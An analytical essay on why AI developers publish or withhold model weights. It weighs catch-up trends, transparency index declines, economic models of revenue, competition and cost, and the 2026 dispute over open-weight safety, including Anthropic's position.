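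Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single trend line in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. On their account, a closed developer opens a gap at the start of an era with a new technique, and open developers then work out the technique and catch up. In the first era, the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 was 35.8 points on their composite score. In the second, the gap between o1-preview and R1 was 12.1 points, and an updated R1 closed it 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the third, which concerns models that carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

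They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are very few to support such a rule, and they chose both the benchmarks and the models that mark each start and finish. They also say they still prefer Anthropic's closed Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite. Developers can train for public benchmarks, so the scores may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are in use.

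The two accounts can both be right, since a gap that repeatedly opens and closes can still average three or four months. Neither shows much about whether individual developers become less open, because the developers supplying the best open models keep changing. Meta supplied the strongest one in the summer of 2024, DeepSeek in early 2025, and Z.ai and Moonshot in the spring of 2026. When Meta withheld Muse Spark, its own best open model was already about 17 points below GLM-5.1. The decision therefore left the best publicly downloadable model unchanged, but releasing Muse Spark would have cut the open models' distance from the frontier that April from about eight points to three.

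### What developers disclose

Weights are only one part of openness, and the record on disclosure looks worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 across 13 companies. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Of the six companies the index has covered every year, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

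Part of the fall comes from a harder test, on which a company could disclose as much as before and still lose points. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately raised the standard for several others. In 2024, for instance, a company earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

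Companies also cooperated less. Bommasani and colleagues note that 74% of the companies they contacted in 2024 agreed to report on their own practices, compared with 30% in 2025. Mistral was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its answers from public documents. That could explain some of its 37-point drop, since companies had used their 2024 reports to reveal things they had never published. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic also stopped and lost only five points.

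Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that scored well overall, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The new questions are also less likely to explain the reversal in the rankings than the fall in the average, because all six companies faced the same ones, although the new selection may have suited some of them better.

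The changes in index scores don't track how close each company was to the frontier. The index scored each company's flagship as of May 2025, which was Llama 4 for Meta and Medium 3 for Mistral. Those two companies' scores fell the most, and both models were about 12 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's scale. Google and Anthropic were much closer to the frontier, and their index scores fell by six and five points. Meta's score also fell almost a year before Muse Spark, while the company was still publishing its flagship's weights.

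Wan and colleagues found one sign of a link between secrecy and the frontier. Developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that, by outside estimates, used the most. But this compares different companies at one moment, so it has the same weakness as Habibi's regression.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee disclosure either. The five developers with open-weight flagships outscored the eight others on average, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, with IBM's 95 the highest in the index's history, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. DeepSeek's open weights make it the strongest counterexample to the claim that openness recedes near the frontier, but it scored 32, three points below OpenAI's closed o3 in the index's published totals.

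## Why developers close: revenue, rivals, cost and safety

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 when it outscored every other open model, while Alibaba withheld those of Qwen2.5-Max even though people could already download a better model. Benchmark positions can't explain both decisions. Companies also differ in how they earn money, whom they compete with, how much they must spend and how much harm they fear from their models. These pressures often coincide, as when OpenAI gave both revenue and misuse as reasons for keeping GPT-3's weights private. But each pressure should lead to closure in different circumstances, so the cases help somewhat in telling them apart.

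### Revenue: when giving a model away pays

A company that keeps its weights private can charge for access. Habibi, whose regression linked closure to a lead over open models, also built a theoretical model of why a company interested only in profit might give up that income by releasing its weights.

The theory describes one technology firm whose language model is better than the best free one. Many software applications could earn more by using a language model. The firm owns some of these applications, as Meta owns Instagram and WhatsApp, and other companies own the rest. Whoever builds a language model into an application also improves that language model a little. In each period, the firm either publishes its weights permanently or keeps them private for one more period. The two choices have these values:

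*V*(open) = profit from own applications + *β* × next period's *V*(open)

*V*(closed) = profit from own applications + API sales + *β* × the larger of next period's *V*(open) and *V*(closed)

The discount factor *β* is below one, so the firm values later profits less than immediate ones. Only a closed model brings in API sales. The benefit of publishing comes later, when outsiders' improvements have made the firm's own applications more profitable. If the firm stays closed, it alone improves its model, while outsiders improve the free model they use instead.

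Customers will pay only for what a closed model offers beyond free ones, so API sales rise with the firm's lead. Habibi shows that if publishing and withholding are equally valuable to the firm at some level of quality, it publishes any model below that threshold and withholds any model above it. The threshold rises as free models improve, so a firm may publish a model that it would have withheld a year earlier.

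The number of applications a company owns also affects whether it gains more by publishing its model or keeping it closed. The following figures are invented. Suppose there are 100 applications and each earns $10 million a year. If a company publishes its model, outside improvements raise the profit of its own applications by 10% if it owns two, 8% if it owns 20, and only 0.1% if it owns 90. The gain is small at 90 because few outsiders remain and the company's own staff have already made most of the possible improvements. If the company keeps its model closed, it earns $0.1 million a year from each application it doesn't own when the model's lead over free models is small, and $0.3 million when the lead is large.

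| Applications owned | Gain from outside improvements | API sales, small lead | API sales, large lead | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $9.8 million | $29.4 million | Close in both cases |
| 20 | $16 million | $8 million | $24 million | Publish with a small lead, close with a large one |
| 90 | $0.9 million | $1 million | $3 million | Close in both cases |

Only the company with 20 applications ever publishes, because it has enough products to benefit from outside work and there are enough outsiders to do that work. Its threshold is the lead at which each outside application would pay $0.2 million. Willingness to publish first rises with company size and then falls, a relationship Habibi calls an inverted U. The theory's parameter values are "not to be taken literally", so they can't be used to estimate how large a lead would make a real company close.

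Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the applications that could use a language model, which puts them near the top of the curve. Meta is the main example. In June 2023 Zuckerberg told employees that Meta would build generative AI "into every single one of our products", and later that year he said he didn't expect Llama to earn much in the near term. By contrast, a practitioner interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said start-ups were unlikely to publish models because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have".

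The theory depends on outsiders doing useful work, and Habibi found some evidence that they do. After Meta announced the first LLaMA, language-model researchers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 40% to 140% relative to that of programmers working on unrelated software, depending on the method and period. The increase was already visible before OpenAI released GPT-4, less than three weeks after LLaMA. However, contributions to public projects rose clearly only among academics, and more activity on GitHub doesn't necessarily mean better Meta products.

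The revenue explanation fits several cases well. Mistral had few products apart from its models, and it withheld the weights of Mistral Large when it had a lead it could sell. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which had no lead, and sold access to GPT-5. Meta published Llama while it had no plans to sell access, and withheld Muse Wonder once it had a paid API. Muse Spark's lead was only about two points larger than Llama 3.1's on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error, so a change in what Meta hoped to earn from API sales explains its shift better than the lead crossing a threshold.

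DeepSeek and Moonshot are harder to explain, because both had few products of their own yet published leading open models. Moonshot kept some chance of income by requiring large hosting companies to reach an agreement with it. Habibi's theory leaves out this option because it assumes that a published model earns no fees. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone host its models without payment or a separate agreement. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that the Chinese industry has "real idealists", whom a theory based only on profit can't account for.

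Alibaba, by contrast, withheld Qwen2.5-Max when it had many products and no lead, although Habibi's theory predicts that a developer in that position would publish. Perhaps customers would pay for a convenient service even when a better model was free. Google withheld PaLM in 2022 without selling access to it. That makes some sense if Google expected to sell access later, since publishing can't be undone.

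*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) predicts instead that absolute capability leads developers to close their models. In the paper's game, a developer chooses how open to make a general model, and a specialist company then adapts it. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt and improves the developer's reputation, but reduces its direct revenue. The more capable the model is to begin with, the more the developer prefers to close it, even when openness would greatly improve the developer's reputation.

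This result depends heavily on Qiu and colleagues' assumption that the specialist can add at most half a unit of performance, however good the original model is. Outside help therefore matters less as models improve. Their game also has no free rival model, so a lead over one can't affect the outcome. In Habibi's regression, absolute quality had almost no effect after accounting for the lead, which is weak evidence for Habibi's version. Qiu and colleagues point out that better models tend to have more closed components, but their comparison covers many developers at once and doesn't show any of them changing policy.

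Björkegren (2026) writes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that some observers linked secrecy to money, because developers became secretive just as their models became economically useful. He also cites two studies that found open models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of equal capability. A developer that publishes its weights might have to cut its prices sharply to compete with other companies hosting the same model, although this didn't happen immediately with Kimi K3.

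### Rivals: what competitors can learn

Even a developer that sells nothing may want to keep its work from competitors. Competitors who read a research paper must still pay to train a model using its ideas, but released weights give them a finished model whose design they can inspect. They can also train their own model on the finished model's answers, a method called distillation, though API access is enough for that.

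Withholding weights therefore protects a model's design better than its capabilities. Anthropic wants governments to stop "industrial-scale distillation operations", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says have helped Chinese developers come within a few months of American ones despite having fewer chips. Many other companies want narrower action. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a jointly signed open letter dated 24 July, defends distillation as a common way to improve models and asks governments to act only against unlawful copying.

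If a developer imposes a restriction because it fears competitors, it is likely to withhold whatever would help them most, including papers and training details that pose no danger to the public. Google's 2023 rule on papers fits this closely, as do OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 and Alibaba's silence about how it made Qwen4-Max cheaper to run. xAI's ban on using Grok-2 to train other large models also fits.

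Competition can also make a developer more open. Companies often publish models to win customers and attract outside developers, according to *From OSS to Open Source AI*, and ChinaTalk observes that an open model gets attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to buy. Moonshot had strong American and Chinese competitors when it published Kimi K3 and explained the model in detail. Competition alone therefore doesn't predict whether a developer will keep its models open or closed. That depends on whether the developer has more to lose from being copied or from being ignored.

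*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyzes this trade-off for a developer that expects a new competitor. The developer's customer is a company that builds an application, such as a programming assistant. The customer can use only the established developer's model in the first period but can switch to the newcomer's in the second.

"Openness" in this theory covers documentation, tools and legal rights as well as weights. Greater openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more and pays more in fees. But it also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt, because the customer can reuse some of what the established developer published. Experience has the opposite effect. As the customer works with a model, it learns the model's faults and how to correct for them, and it would lose some of that knowledge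 by switching. The customer stays if

*kQ* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much it used the model in the first period, *η* is the developer's openness in that period, and *k* is how much the customer learns from each unit of use. The developer has three strategies:

- **Harvest:** charge a high fee, be fully open and let the customer leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge a high fee and restrict openness just enough to keep the customer.
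- **Dominate:** charge a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily, which lets the developer be more open and still keep the customer.

The table shows profits under these strategies, in arbitrary units, using the parameter values that Xu and colleagues chose for one illustration.

| Learning, *k* | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Best strategy | Openness, as share of maximum |
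|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.1 | Harvest | 100% |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.2 | Defend | 22% |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | Dominate | 86% |

When customers learn little from using a model, keeping them is too expensive, so the developer opens up and earns what it can before they leave. When they learn somewhat more, the developer can keep them by closing. When they learn more still, their experience keeps them from leaving, and the developer can open up again. Because openness falls and then rises as customers learn more, a developer that restricts its model isn't necessarily moving away from openness for good.

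Xu and colleagues compare markets in which customers learn at different rates, so the fall and rise don't predict what will happen from year to year. They also hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and leave its effect to future research, so their theory can't test whether developers close as they near the frontier. It does show that a developer could have a reason to close, and later a reason to reopen, without its model improving relative to the others.

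Matching the strategies to real companies is difficult because, without measurements of how much customers learn, almost any mix of price and openness could seem to fit one of them. Xu and colleagues mention Muse Spark and gpt-oss as examples of why the question matters, but don't claim that Meta or OpenAI followed any of the three strategies. Stability's licence of July 2024 looks a little like Dominate, since it combined lower fees with looser terms, but users' anger is a simpler explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring customers' learning by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing their costs of adapting that model and a competitor's to new tasks.

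### Cost: whether training bills force developers to close

A developer has already paid to build a leading model by the time it decides whether to publish the weights. That expense matters mainly because the next model will cost at least as much, and investors will pay for it only if they expect a return.

ChinaTalk used this argument to explain why Alibaba and Z.ai had released closed models in the spring of 2026. Publishing weights had brought Chinese developers attention and users, but not enough money. Western venture capital, about six times the size of China's, was going entirely to American laboratories. Investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents and spent heavily on chips, but had given developers little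 direct support. ChinaTalk concluded that the developers were turning to closed models to earn revenue and attract investors. Smaller open models would still help them find customers abroad, but wouldn't pay for the largest data centres.

This explains why a developer might publish small models and sell its flagship, as Alibaba did that spring. It is less useful for predicting what Chinese developers do in general, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba itself all published the weights of leading models in the following months. Shortage of money does not seem decisive, because Moonshot, a start-up, went on publishing while Alibaba, a large and established company, withheld Qwen4-Max.

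Financial pressure is clearer in the licences that Moonshot and Alibaba attached to their largest models in 2026. These licences let a developer seek money from the companies most able to pay while everyone else keeps access to the weights. Stability's 2023 memberships were a similar compromise and are still the best example of a developer tightening its terms because it needed money.

Outside China, developers facing high training costs have made different choices. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights after turning to outside investors. But Meta paid to train the largest Llama 3.1 model and released its weights, because it could afford to and expected to benefit through its other products. Meta's spending had grown a great deal by 2026, which may have changed that calculation. However, training costs have risen for nearly every leading developer, including those that still publish their weights,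 so high costs alone can't make a developer close.

Free models add to the pressure on small developers in another way. In Habibi's theory, when the best open model is already good, a new model costs more to develop, and only large firms still expect to profit from building a better one. A small company that does build one has a strong reason to charge for it. Running costs, however, favour publication. Qiu and colleagues point out that people who download a model pay for the computers that run it, whereas a closed developer must provide them.

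### Safety: dangerous capabilities and releases nobody can reverse

The safety argument for withholding weights can rest on the possible dangers of future models, even if today's open models aren't dangerous. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might pose the most extreme risks, for instance by helping people without expertise obtain biological weapons or by giving attackers much better ways to break into computer systems. They thought the models of the time had arguably not crossed that threshold.

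They wrote that publishing such a model would be worse than selling access to it, because people could remove its safeguards, train it in new dangerous skills and keep using it even if it caused harm. The developer could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone use it, and people who wanted to exploit the fault would have good reason to keep the old one.

Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had made ordinary software safer, because outsiders find faults and programmers fix them. They expected this to work less well for highly capable models, whose faults take longer to investigate and often have no simple fix. They recommended that developers assess what people could do with a model after modifying it, release models in stages, and give researchers supervised access. They thought some models should stay closed "at least initially", until society was better able to cope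 with them. Their argument supports withholding particular models and reviewing the decision later, but it doesn't justify keeping every flagship closed indefinitely.

The argument became a public dispute again in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the launch of Kimi K3 prompted technology companies to write an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August and that OpenAI joined after the first signatories. Microsoft later counted more than 270 organisations.

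The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models also carry risks, because someone can steal or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If many people can study a model, more of them can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

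Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Black Forest Labs all signed the letter, though each had withheld the weights of at least one of its best models. In it, they asked the government to let developers publish weights, but they did not commit to publishing their own. A company can want the freedom to release a model like gpt-oss and still sell access to a closed flagship. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what its signatories will do with their next models.

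Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, Amodei published a reply denying that he had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and describing those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

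Amodei disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software companies, by contrast, can sometimes repair a flaw within days. Both sides could be right if open models help defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology. Amodei wanted tests to settle the question before each release. He also thought new training methods might make open models safer, and cited work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

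### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

Critics accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The suspicion is reasonable, because a closed developer with a large lead would profit if open models became weaker. In Habibi's theory, such a firm gains from regulation that slows outside work on open models, while a firm with a small lead gains from supporting that work. OpenAI and Google signed the letter just after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, when, under this theory, they would be friendlier to open weights.

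A commercial advantage doesn't make a safety concern false, and nobody outside a company can observe its motives directly. But some of its behaviour would make little sense without a real concern about safety. Four signs are useful:

- The developer tests what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, and publishes the results.
- It restricts what is dangerous and shares what isn't, such as a general description of the training data.
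- It relaxes the restriction when tests are reassuring or when equally capable models are already public.
- It gives up income for safety, for instance by refusing to sell a dangerous capability through its API as well.

| Restriction | Published evidence of danger | Limited to what was dangerous? | Relaxed as the evidence changed? | Gave up income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Outside studies, after the first release | Mostly | Yes, within nine months | Had nothing to sell |
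| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2023 | Risk tests, but later ones found little added biological risk | No, also withheld a description of the data | No | No, sold access |
| Google, research papers, 2023 | None reported | No | Not for safety reasons | No |
| Stability, new licences, 2023 | None | No, the fees depended on a company's size | Only after users complained | No, sold memberships |
| Meta, Muse Spark, 2026 | Tests could not rule out high risk | No, also withheld the model's size and design | Partly, published a later version | At first, then sold access |
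| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max, 2026 | None reported | Unclear | Not so far | No, sold access |

The safety explanation is most credible for GPT-2. OpenAI published the full model even though some outside studies were worrying, so it wasn't simply looking for reasons to stay closed. The explanation is less credible for GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the weights private even after similar models were public, when the remaining benefit of doing so was mostly commercial.

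Meta's safety argument for withholding Muse Spark is partly convincing. Its tests gave the company a reason to hesitate, but the later release of Muse Spark Open weakens the argument. Safety is a much weaker explanation for withholding Muse Ember, which scores far below models that anyone can download.

The four signs can't always show a developer's motive. OpenAI's decisions to publish the weights of gpt-oss and withhold those of GPT-5 suited both its safety concerns and its sales, so they reveal little about which mattered more.

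Moonshot took precautions with K3.1 Pro without closing it. Its own tests suggest that the precautions were weak, but outsiders can check this because the weights are public.

Anthropic has not changed its policy on releasing weights, but its proposals can still be compared with its interests. The stricter limits it proposes on chip exports and distillation would address its stated fears and also hold back its Chinese competitors. The mandatory testing it proposes for closed models would impose costs and possible delays on Anthropic itself. This is harder to explain as self-interest, although a large company can bear such costs more easily than a small one. If governments required these tests, a developer whose model passed them even with its safeguards removed would find it much harder to cite safety as its reason for withholding the weights.
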